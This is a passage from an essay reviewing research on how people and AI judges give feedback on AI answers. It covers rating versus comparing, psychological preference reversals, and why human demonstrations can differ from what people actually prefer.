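*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of separate groups by having the same annotators rate and compare the answers. Each annotator saw a prompt with two answers, scored both on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which was better and by how much. Annotators could reject both answers as invalid but couldn't call them equal.

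Ratings and comparisons agreed far better than in the earlier study. The gap between two answers' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference between them. When annotators strongly preferred one answer, the scores differed by three or four points 93% of the time.

However, the design makes high agreement likely. Someone who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 will probably remember this when asked which is better, and choosing the lower-scored answer would mean contradicting themselves. This influence of an earlier response on a later one is called *carry-over*. It can hide a mode effect because the second judgment partly repeats the first. The annotators also saw both answers while rating, so their scores may already have reflected a comparison.

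Averaging and filtering the preferences probably raised the correlation further. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences, then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely. These steps raised agreement between annotators, measured by a weighted kappa, from 0.49 to 0.84. Because the 0.90 correlation was calculated from these filtered averages, an individual annotator's ratings and comparisons would probably match less well.

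When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. The researchers conclude that comparisons capture differences too small to show on a five-point scale. That seems right for at least some of these pairs, and it wouldn't be a mode effect. But the guidelines also told annotators to prefer the shorter answer if the two were otherwise tied, so some of the 45.5% may reflect that instruction rather than a difference in quality that annotators noticed.

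The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has over 40,000 pairs. Its guidelines instructed annotators to make their helpfulness scores consistent with their preference and to let the scores determine its strength. A gap of up to one point between the two scores goes with "slightly better", one to two points with "better", and two or more with "much better". This is a sensible way to get clean training data, but it makes the data useless for detecting a mode effect, because annotators who noticed a conflict between their scores and their preference were supposed to resolve it.

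One of the two human studies collected ratings and comparisons from separate groups of workers, which overstates how much any one person's ratings and comparisons disagree. The other collected both from the same person in one sitting, which understates the disagreement.

### AI judges

A language model used as a judge can rate an answer and later compare it with another without access to the earlier score, so the rating doesn't influence the comparison. Collecting both kinds of feedback this way tests whether the format affects the model's judgments, but not whether it affects people's.

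Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models score and compare answers to 650 questions, with six answers to each. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, one model wrote all six, so they were much closer in quality. The researchers also made each comparison in both orders, which provides a noise floor for the judge. Here are the results for two of the judges:

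| Judge | Answers | Comparisons in opposite orders disagree | Scores and comparisons disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | Easy | 14.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | Hard | 43.6% | 58.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Easy | 7.2% | 31.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Hard | 25.0% | 67.5% |

In every row, changing the format caused more disagreement than changing the order, especially for Gemini. Some of this extra disagreement must come from tied scores, which are likely when answers are close. Feng and colleagues don't report how many mismatches were ties and how many were reversals, so the results are good evidence that the formats produce different labels but weaker evidence that those labels contradict each other.

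The results also show that disagreement rates depend heavily on the choice of answers. GPT-5-Chat's rate nearly tripled between the easy and hard sets. Twenty graduate students also compared answers to a sample of 50 questions. When different students judged the same pair in opposite orders, their choices were inconsistent 14.5% of the time on easy pairs and 33.2% on hard ones. The Alpaca answers in the 2023 study resemble the hard set because one model wrote them all, so the 60% figure would probably have been much lower for answers of clearly different quality.

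*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether style sways AI judges more when they compare answers or when they score them. Four judges from the Llama and Qwen families of open models first indicated which of two answers they favoured. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, under instructions not to change the facts, and the judges evaluated the answers again. They switched their preference in about 35% of cases when comparing but in only about 9% when scoring.

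Scores may be more stable than comparisons partly because they seldom separate two answers, and so seldom reverse their order. In a second test, both answers followed the same formatting instructions, which a program could check, and differed only in style. The judges were told to consider only formatting, so a tie was correct. Depending on the model, scores tied in 85–93% of cases and comparisons in only 2–7%.

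But bluntness can't fully explain this. The researchers also made some answers break one, two or three of the formatting instructions and sound assertive. The compliant answer still usually scored higher, but comparisons became much less accurate, particularly when the assertive answer broke only one or two instructions. Comparing seems to have drawn the judges' attention to a difference in tone that they had been told to ignore.

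This favours scoring for tasks with clear rules, such as following a required format. The advantage of scoring is less clear in open-ended conversation, where a more confident or polite answer may suit the user better, so a switch in preference is not necessarily a mistake. Tripathi and colleagues also tested no human judges. The orange-peeling example fits their pattern, since raters applied the rules and people comparing answers rewarded the livelier text, but it is only one example.

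### A recent test with lawyers

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test with people. In it, 51 lawyers judged AI answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers to each task under prompts that called for excellent, good or intermediate work. The lawyers alternated between scoring three answers to one task against a detailed checklist written by legal experts and comparing three answers to the next task in pairs.

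Lawyers favoured the answer with the higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, while their checklist scores favoured it 54.2% of the time. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a checklist took 4.7. Each lawyer used both formats and the tasks came in random order, so selection is unlikely to explain the gap.

However, length explains much of the comparisons' advantage, because the answers intended to be better were usually longer. The researchers therefore collected 300 more comparisons, regenerating the weaker answer to reverse which one was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, the success rate is about 56%, close to the checklist's 54%.

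How to interpret this depends on whether the extra length was useful. Yang and colleagues point out that good legal work often covers more exceptions and details, so a preference for longer answers need not be a bias. But if the extra length was padding, the lawyers were mostly rewarding something that rightly earned no points on the checklist. The checklist also differs from an ordinary rating because its writers chose in advance what would earn points. About three quarters of its items gave the same points to answers meant to differ in quality, so a better checklist might have narrowed the gap.

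No lawyer in the study judged the same task in both formats, so the results can't show how often a lawyer's scores and comparisons would have conflicted. There still seems to be no published study in which the same people score AI answers one at a time and then compare the same answers after long enough to forget their scores. Until there is one, we won't know how often people contradict themselves across the two formats.

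## Why the form of the question changes which qualities count

Psychologists have run this kind of experiment on gambles since the 1970s. People chose between two bets, later named a selling price for each, and often set a higher price on the bet they had turned down.

That result violates *procedure invariance*, the assumption in standard decision theory that equivalent ways of asking give the same order of preference. Someone who prefers A to B should choose A over B, demand a higher price for A and give A a higher rating, apart from random mistakes. Psychologists call it a *preference reversal* when the order changes systematically with the way of asking. Most of the experiments concern bets, products and job candidates, so their numbers don't carry over to chatbot answers, though their explanations might.

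### Choosing bets and pricing them

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

In the first experiment, 173 male students imagined playing the bets and picked one from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and stated the lowest price they would accept for each. The table shows how the answers combined across six pairs.

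| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose the safe bet** | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| **Chose the long shot** | 3.1% | 45.9% |

After choosing the safe bet, students priced the long shot higher 83% of the time. After choosing the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time.

Random error doesn't easily explain such a lopsided table. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which people have one true order of preference but make mistakes at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. If p is the probability of truly preferring the safe bet, p × (1 − p) would have to be 0.295 to match the data. That product can't exceed 0.25, so no combination of preferences and error rates in the model fits.

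Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student from a later experiment who chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times he was asked. But he priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. If he had only been asked to choose, or only to price, his preference between the bets would have looked consistent.

Their explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people pricing a bet begin with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. The safe bet starts at $4 and needs hardly any adjustment, while the long shot starts at $16 and needs a lot. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. A quality gets more weight when the answer uses the same units, a general principle psychologists call *scale compatibility*.

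A second experiment, with 49 pairs and buying prices instead of selling prices, supports this. The larger the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's, the more often people priced the long shot above the safe bet (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of prizes had no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). The difference in possible losses correlated at 0.82 with choosing the safe bet but did not affect the two bets' prices differently.

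I expect scale compatibility to matter less for ordinary ratings of chatbot answers, because a score from 1 to 7 shares no units with accuracy or clarity.

The form of the question could matter more where a quality is expressed as a number, such as a word count, or where labellers name a sum of money, as they did for Whitfill and Slocum. Someone putting a price on an answer may think first of what a mistake would cost.

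### Choosing and matching

*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compared choosing with *matching*, in which people fill in a missing value to make two options equally attractive. One problem described two road-safety programmes for Israel, where about 600 people died in traffic accidents each year. The first would cut annual deaths to 500 for $55 million, and the second would cut them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of those choosing between the programmes picked the more expensive one.

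Another group, the matching group, saw the same figures with one cost left blank and gave the cost that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who answers $40 million for the first programme should reject it at $55 million. By that reasoning, only about 4% of the matching group favoured the expensive programme.

Most people consider lives more important than money, and when they choose between options, "it saves more lives" is reason enough. In matching, they have to make the options equal, so they must decide how many millions 70 lives are worth. Choice tends to favour the option that does better on the most important quality, which is called the *prominence effect*. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* attributes this effect to the goal of the task, arguing that people give the main quality more weight when they have to tell options apart than when they have to make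 them equal.

Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favoured the option with the better main quality most often when they chose between options or said how strongly they preferred one, and least often when they matched options or gave monetary values. Ratings seem to fall between these two groups.

If judges regard accuracy as the most important quality of a medical answer, comparisons should favour accurate answers more than ratings do. Asking how strong the preference is would make little difference, but asking for a price might change the result. The AI judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested don't fit the prediction well, since an assertive tone swayed their comparisons more than their scores.

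### Judging together and apart

Choosing and pricing differ in the kind of answer people give, and usually also in whether they see the alternatives. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the kind of answer the same. He asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

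Students who saw both dictionaries offered an average of $27 for the larger one and $19 for the intact one. Students who saw only one offered an average of $20 for the larger dictionary and $24 for the intact one. The change between the two conditions was much too large to attribute to chance, but the $4 gap between the separate groups could, on its own, have been due to chance (p = 0.1).

Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, while everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. In *separate evaluation*, where people see only one option, the cover largely determines the price they would pay. In *joint evaluation*, where they see both, the number of entries also matters because one dictionary obviously has twice as many. *Evaluability* is how easily someone can tell, without a comparison, whether a value is good or bad.

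If this is right, explaining the difficult quality should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One had 0.003% distortion and held 5 discs, and the other had 0.01% distortion and held 20. All the students learned that less distortion meant better sound, but only some learned that most players fall between 0.002% and 0.012%. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average prices.

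| Information and viewing | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| No range, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| No range, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, seen together | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, seen alone | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared when the researcher added one sentence about the usual range. This is stronger evidence than the dictionary result because the researcher changed the supposed cause.

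Evaluability may explain some of the reversals between bets, since people in those experiments saw two bets when choosing and one when pricing. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* separated the effect of the task from the effect of seeing one bet or two. People preferred the riskier bets in both choice and pricing when they evaluated them separately, and the less risky ones in both when they evaluated them jointly. That leaves less for scale compatibility to explain. Evaluability doesn't account for the road-safety result, though, because people in the matching task saw both programmes.

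The qualities that are hard to evaluate also vary with the judge. A pharmacist can spot the pravastatin error in the readable statin answer without help, but may not realise how dense the other answer is until a three-sentence version appears beside it. A crowd worker can easily tell that an answer is hard to read, but may notice the error only because the other answer contradicts it. Comparing should therefore give more weight to readability for the pharmacist and to accuracy for the crowd worker.

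Prominence predicts that comparing favours accuracy for both the crowd worker and the pharmacist. The two mechanisms therefore lead to the same prediction for the crowd worker but conflicting predictions for the pharmacist, so theory alone can't settle whether a pharmacist's comparisons will favour accuracy.

### A weighted sum with different weights

The simplest model that covers these effects treats the value of an answer as a weighted sum of its qualities, and lets the weights depend on the channel:

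**value in a channel = (accuracy weight in that channel × accuracy) + (readability weight in that channel × readability)**

Suppose the pharmacist gives the two statin answers the following scores out of 10. When rating the answers, the pharmacist gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and readability a weight of 0.3. When comparing them, the pharmacist gives both qualities a weight of 0.5.

| | Dense answer | Readable answer |
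|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 6 |
| Readability | 4 | 9 |
| Value when rating | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Value when comparing | 6.5 | 7.5 |

The ranking of the two answers reverses, although the pharmacist's opinion of each answer's accuracy and readability stays the same. Moving from rating to comparing lowers the dense answer's score by 1.0 and raises the readable one's by 0.6, so the channel effect differs between the answers.

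The dense answer scores 3 points higher on accuracy and 5 lower on readability, so it has the higher weighted score whenever accuracy gets more than 0.625 of the total weight. Lowering accuracy's weight from 0.7 to 0.5 reverses the order, but raising it by the same amount, to 0.9, does not. If one answer is better on both qualities, no positive weights can reverse the order. An experiment can therefore find few reversals even when the channel strongly affects the weights, because few of its pairs involve a close trade-off.

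Some evidence suggests that the model is too simple. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that changing only the weights could not account for their data on gambles. Under some conditions, people seemed to add probability and value when rating a gamble's attractiveness, but multiply them when pricing it. Multiplying the pharmacist's scores gives 36 for the dense answer and 54 for the readable one, so changing how the scores are combined can reverse the answers' order even if the weights stay the same.

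The weights are also hard to interpret. Hsee and colleagues gave 294 students a fictional applicant's score on an unfamiliar exam and asked them to rate the applicant's potential from 0 to 10. When the students knew nothing else about the exam, the average rating rose only from 5.1 to 5.8 as the score went from 1,100 to 1,400. When they knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, it rose from 3.0 to 8.3.

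A weighted sum fitted to the first group would give the exam a small weight because the students couldn't tell what the scores meant, which could be mistaken for not caring about the exam. A low weight on readability in someone's ratings could likewise mean that they don't value it, or that they don't know how readable a statin answer can be. Examples of good and bad answers would help if they lack that knowledge, but would do little if they don't value readability.

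### Incentives, practice and repeated choices

The students in the first betting experiment had nothing at stake, so they may not have thought hard. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to rule this out by giving 14 students lengthy instructions and playing the bets for real money. Six of them reversed every time they chose the safe bet, and five more did so sometimes. Their *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

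Economists were sceptical of preference reversals. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) expected the effect to disappear, or at least shrink a great deal, under stronger incentives and stricter controls, but it persisted. *Preference Reversals* (2010), a later paper on incentives, notes that overall reversal rates had changed little in these early tests.

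Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) then asked which answer was responsible for the inconsistency. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter can offer a sure $5 against each bet. If the person takes the $5 over the long shot, they overpriced the long shot. If they turn down the $5 for the safe bet, they underpriced the safe bet. The remaining possibility is that their preferences are *intransitive*, meaning that they go in a circle: the person prefers the long shot to $5, $5 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot.

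In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) found that preference reversals came mainly from overpricing the long shot, with some underpricing of the safe bet. Intransitivity accounted for perhaps 5–10% of the effect. Loomes and Pogrebna are wary of the word "overpricing" here, because participants' pay depended only on which bet they priced higher, so participants had no reason to get the amounts right.

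Loomes and Pogrebna instead inferred prices from repeated choices. In one experiment, 101 people chose between a long shot (a 30% chance of £40) and each of nine sure amounts from £4 to £12, making each choice four times. They did the same for a safe bet (a 70% chance of £15). The sure amount that someone accepts half the time is a good estimate of what the bet is worth to them. The median estimate was a little over £9 for the safe bet and £7 for the long shot, and people chose the safe bet over the long shot 83% of the time. Only 10 of the 101 showed a strict reversal in either direction.

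When people stated prices directly, the usual preference reversals returned strongly. This suggests that choices mostly follow one consistent order and that naming a number adds some other influence.

Charles Plott, of the 1979 study, later argued that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them, so their first answer to an unfamiliar question is a poor guide to what they prefer. The best support comes from *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1993), in which people bid for bets in repeated auctions. Reversals appeared in the first round, but by the fifth the bids were mostly consistent with people's choices. People who priced the bets individually, without an auction, gave similar results at first, but their prices didn't become as consistent by the fifth round, so repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough. Bidders may also have partly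 learned what others would pay.

Someone labelling chatbot answers repeats the task many times but rarely finds out whether a judgment was a mistake by their own standards. Even if Plott is right about markets, labellers may never reach the stage where their preferences settle.

### Is there a true evaluation to recover?

People may have stable preferences that some questions measure badly, or they may construct their preferences while answering. Ghafouri and colleagues take the second view of much feedback data.

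The student who gave the same conflicting answers three times shows that a constructed preference need not be erratic. Loomes and Pogrebna also found that people behaved regularly when choosing and when pricing, but apparently thought very differently in the two tasks. A lopsided pattern of reversals doesn't prove that preferences are constructed, because noise around a stable preference can also produce one. In one of Loomes and Pogrebna's illustrations, 100 people value both bets equally but are less sure about the long shot. If each person chooses once between the two bets and once between each bet and a fixed sum, 12 or 13 will show a circular preference in the usual direction and only two or three in the other.

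The mechanisms seem to call for different answers. Scale compatibility often looks like a mistake. One student, challenged about his price for a long shot, admitted, "I'm afraid I wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29", referring to the odds of winning. Of the 11 students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so after learning that a trader could exploit their answers to take points from them indefinitely, and two refused to change anything. The interviewers pressed quite hard, so some students may have given in without being convinced.

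The evaluability effect looks more like a result of missing information. The students who paid less for the 20-disc player after learning the range had found out that its sound was poor, and someone with stable tastes would also have paid less.

Prominence is harder to reconcile with a stable preference. Both groups in the road-safety study had nearly all the same facts, and neither overlooked anything obvious. Yet their answers implied very different values for a life, and it isn't clear that either value was the real one. Likewise, a labeller comparing medical answers might reject any that contains an error, but accept a small error for a large gain in clarity when made to state a trade-off. More practice might settle how the labeller weighs accuracy against clarity, or the labeller might simply have to decide.

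Sunstein (2018) points out in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that it is also an open question whether to trust joint or separate evaluation. Separate evaluation can lead to clear mistakes. Hsee (1998) found that people judging one dinnerware set at a time valued 24 intact pieces above a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. But joint evaluation can exaggerate differences that nobody would otherwise notice. A patient asking about grapefruit juice normally sees one answer, so a slight difference in tone that stands out in a comparison may not matter to them, while a wrong drug name matters even if they don't notice it.

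## When what people demonstrate is not what they approve of

In the experiments on bets and dictionaries, people judged options that someone else had prepared. Demonstrators have to produce an option themselves, and they might not choose it if someone else offered it.

### Drivers as passengers

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested whether people want a self-driving car to drive as they do. Fifteen students each drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. They returned on a later date to ride through parts of the course as passengers in four simulated cars. One car repeated the participant's own driving, one repeated another participant's, one drove aggressively and one drove defensively. None of the participants knew that their own driving was among the four. Pilot participants had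 recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator, so the researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the tasks and smoothed the steering.

For each of four driving tasks, participants rated every car from 1 to 7 on how much they would like to use it every day and how closely it resembled their own driving. The researchers also scored how defensive each style was, using measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

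On average, participants' favourite driving style was more defensive than their own (t = −2.58, p = 0.012). The difference was statistically clear in only two tasks: changing lanes in front of a fast-approaching car and turning left at a traffic light. In one of the other tasks, the favourite style was on average more aggressive than participants' own. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own in at least one task.

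Most participants thought they were choosing their own style. In each task, 80–93% gave their top rating to the car they considered most like themselves, and the defensiveness scores of the style they preferred and the style they thought was theirs correlated at 0.86. But 46–67% had picked the wrong car as their own, and the style they thought was theirs correlated with their actual style at only 0.40. One participant, riding in a replay of their own lane change, said the car left more room than they would have.

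Careless ratings wouldn't easily explain the shift towards caution. In the left-turn task, the aggressive car scored −1.82 and the defensive one 0.77, on a scale where the average participant is at about zero. Someone picking among the four cars at random would, on average, have chosen a more aggressive driving style than their own. The p-value is probably too low, though, because the test treats about 60 choices by 15 people as independent. All but three participants were aged 18 to 24, and the simulator didn't move, which may have made speed harder to feel.

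The correlation of 0.86 also has two possible explanations. People may like a car because they believe it drives as they do, or they may credit themselves with whatever driving they like. Participants gave both ratings in the same interview, so the study can't separate these explanations.

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with 32 people in a moving simulator (*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*). They secretly recorded how each person steered along a country road while the computer controlled the speed. Participants later rated their satisfaction with a replay of their own steering at 6.96 out of 10. They gave 8.34 to a passive style that cornered gently and moved away from oncoming trucks, and 5.73 to a sporty one. Only 18% clearly recognised the replay as their own.

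### Three reasons for the gap

People may demonstrate something they don't approve of because they lack the *skill* to do what they want. They may also demonstrate in a different *role* from the one in which they will use the system, as when someone drives in the demonstration but will later be a passenger. Or they may perform the task in an unusual way to make a point to the learner (*communicative intent*).

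The obvious explanation for the driving results is the change of role from driver to passenger, since a passenger can't brake. But skill may also have contributed, especially in the study by Haselberger and colleagues. Half of the participants had never used a driving simulator, and replays of their driving were compared with cars steered by a computer. Some participants may have disliked their unsteady steering more than their driving style.

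Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, largely avoided this problem by training a model on each driver's habits, such as speed, following distance and when to change lanes, and leaving the steering to a standard controller. Twenty-four people then rode in a copy of their own style, a more aggressive version and a more cautious one. More than 25% preferred the cautious version to the copy, but more than 20% preferred the aggressive one. The preference for caution looks much less general with the slips removed, although each percentage represents only a handful of people.

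A survey can remove the effect of driving skill, because nobody has to drive. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people matching questions about how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive, covering topics such as speed and lane changes. On a scale of aggressiveness from 0 to 1, people rated themselves 0.48 on average and the car 0.38, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations.

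The survey and the first driving study both found that people want a cautious car, but their results suggest different reasons. The students gave the highest ratings to the cars they thought drove like them, which suggests that they mainly misjudged their own driving. The survey respondents wanted a car more cautious than they *believed* themselves to be. Distrust of machines may explain part of this preference, since respondents who trusted AI showed no significant difference between the scores for their own driving and for the car they wanted. But that subgroup was smaller, so the test could have missed a modest difference. The survey also relied entirely on self-reports, so it doesn't show how people would actually drive in a demonstration.

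### Recognising more than one can produce

Skill limits are easiest to see with robots. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) had 15 people train a robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. In one condition, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard. In the other, they gave one demonstration and then compared movements the system proposed. Many struggled with the steering ("I had a hard time controlling the robot"), and participants judged the robot trained partly on comparisons significantly better at the task (p = 0.02).

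The robots trained only on demonstrations often didn't try to reach the target. In several cases, the learning method had inferred that the user cared far more about avoiding the block than about reaching the target, so when the block stood closer to the robot in a test, the robot prioritized staying away from it. A user who keeps well clear of a block because the controls are awkward can give the same demonstration as one who hates going near it. Palan and colleagues also blame the lack of variety in the training layouts, so clumsy steering is probably only part of the explanation.

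Writing has a similar limit. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, began by imitating answers from about 40 contractors, according to the outline in *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). Further training then used a reward model to reward InstructGPT's own answers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a later family of chatbots, explains that this second stage is appealing because imitation caps a model at the level of the best annotators' writing, while annotators can still usefully compare two answers that are better than anything they could write. Meta drew this lesson from training the models, not from a controlled experiment.

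Recent comparisons of human and machine text are broadly consistent with it:

- In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real users' answers from an online platform. They found the AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%.
- In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), language-technology researchers often thought that a model's test questions followed the guidelines better than the human originals did.
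- Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to prefer scientific text that a model had reworked, mainly for its clarity and excitement. They disagreed about which version seemed more authentic.
- Annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) tended to favour machine text, except when they could clearly tell which text a person had written.

People don't always prefer a model's reply to a human's. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), in 20 of 23 turns of a conversation, fewer than half of the participants chose the model's reply. The share who chose it ranged from 5% to 68% across turns.

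These results are weaker evidence about demonstrations than they seem. The annotators in *Too Good to Be Real?* did not write the human answers, so their choices may only show that the platform's users write worse than the annotators would. A proper test would have people write an answer, wait until they have forgotten the wording, and then compare it blind with a model's answer.

Even a clear result in such a test would not show that people apply different standards when they write. They may be unable to write the answers they prefer, like the demonstrator who didn't know enough pharmacology to write the best statin answer.

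### Showing and doing

People may behave differently just because they know someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of a cook who washes their hands with great care after touching raw chicken so that a beginner notices. They ran two online experiments with about 60 people each, in which some participants performed a task and others showed it to a learner.

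In the first experiment, participants moved through a grid to one of three possible goals. Some paths made the goal clear before the participant reached it. For two of the goals, people who were showing the task took the more revealing path in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing it.

The second experiment used coloured tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a points penalty. People doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while those showing it took detours across several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth over them, apparently to signal that these tiles were safe. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group. Extra steps carried no penalty, and both groups earned about the same from the task.

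The two groups had the same information about the tiles, so the instructions changed their demonstrations without changing what they knew to be good. A standard learning algorithm recovered the true values of the tiles better from showing than from doing, even though it wasn't designed to account for demonstrators who were trying to teach.

Milli and Dragan (2019) explain in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* why it is risky to try to improve results further by telling the algorithm that the person is teaching. Suppose a robot has to infer whether it may walk on the grass, and starts with yes and no equally likely. If grass is allowed, someone just going somewhere uses the grass half the time and the pavement half the time, while a teacher always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement.

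The robot now sees a person on the pavement. The chance that grass is allowed falls to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or one third, if the robot assumes that the person is just going somewhere, and to zero if it assumes that the person is teaching. If the person was in fact just walking, the teaching assumption makes the robot certain that grass is forbidden when the evidence doesn't justify certainty.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in general when the person and robot share a goal. Taking behaviour at face value is the best way to interpret someone who isn't teaching, and a teacher can only help a robot that interprets behaviour this way. A robot that takes a teacher's behaviour at face value therefore does at least as well as one that expects teaching and doesn't get it.

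They then tried both kinds of robot on the data from the tile experiment. Even with people who had been asked to teach, the robot programmed to treat demonstrations as teaching did slightly worse than the face-value robot, though the difference was not significant. One reason may be that the mathematical model of teaching better described only 70% of those people, while the rest behaved more like people simply doing the task. Giving the robot a mixed model that predicted behaviour much better did not improve its guesses about the tiles.

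It isn't clear how far this carries over from coloured tiles to chatbots, but the instructions for writing demonstrations could plausibly matter in the same way. A pharmacist asked to write an ideal answer about statins might cover every statin to show that completeness is important, but might name only the one a patient takes when answering that patient's message.

### What a learner gets wrong

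AI systems can learn from demonstrations in two main ways. *Imitation learning* copies the behaviour directly, as supervised fine-tuning does with text. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers which reward would make the behaviour sensible, then looks for the best way to obtain it. The table shows how each can go wrong.

| The demonstrator | Imitation learning | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
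| Lacks skill | Copies the slips | Infers that the person wanted the results of the slips |
| Has a different role from the user | Gives a passenger the driver's habits | May infer the driver's reward correctly, but applies it to a passenger |
| Is teaching, but the learner assumes ordinary behaviour | Copies the detours and exaggerations | Usually infers too little from what the person chose to show |
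| Is behaving normally, but the learner assumes teaching | Copies the behaviour as usual | Infers too much from what the person happened not to do |

The rationality parameter in inverse reinforcement learning accounts for random mistakes but not systematic ones, such as always steering wide of the block.

The mismatch between the roles of driver and passenger is harder to detect. The inferred reward could perfectly predict how a person drives and still produce a car they dislike riding in. More demonstrations would only make the learner more confident in that reward, since they would all show the person driving rather than riding.

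### Where demonstrations do better

Demonstrations so far look like the less trustworthy form of feedback, but they can convey a personal style that comparisons may never reveal. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) makes this case with DITTO, a method that needs only a few examples of someone's writing.

In their user study, 16 people, many of them PhD students, each wrote four emails on two topics, such as asking an adviser for feedback. They could start from a draft by GPT-4, and those who did often changed nearly half of it. The researchers used each participant's four emails to train a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The participants then compared pairs of emails on two new topics without knowing which method had produced each email.

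| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Mistral trained on the four emails with DITTO | 68.8% |
| Mistral trained on them by ordinary fine-tuning | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the four emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt written by the participant | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the topic | 27.3% |

This is good evidence that what people demonstrate can match what they approve of, because the people who wrote the examples also judged the results. A model that had learned their style beat GPT-4, a much more capable model that hadn't. GPT-4's emails relied more on stock phrases, such as "I hope this message finds you well."

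Shaikh and colleagues also tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 other authors, where it won 77% of comparisons on average. GPT-4 judged these comparisons by picking the text that sounded more like the author, so the result measures resemblance, which the students in the driving simulator turned out not to want.

DITTO turns each demonstration into many comparisons by assuming that the person's own text is better than anything the model writes. That seems reasonable for an email to one's adviser, but it could easily be false for an answer about drug interactions, given how often people prefer a model's text to a human's. The study didn't test the assumption, since the participants' own emails were not among the options they compared.

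The most striking claim is that four demonstrations work better than 500 comparisons. One of the researchers wrote the demonstrations and also compared 500 pairs of Mistral's answers. Training on those comparisons never brought the model close to the researcher's style. Even when the model had first learned from the demonstrations, which brought its answers closer to that style, 500 comparisons did not match DITTO. The result comes from one person and a final test of 20 pairs, so the exact ratio means little.

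This is probably because none of Mistral's original answers sounded like the researcher, so the pairs didn't differ in the quality that mattered. The result would then reflect the limited options and wouldn't show that people care less about style when they compare answers.

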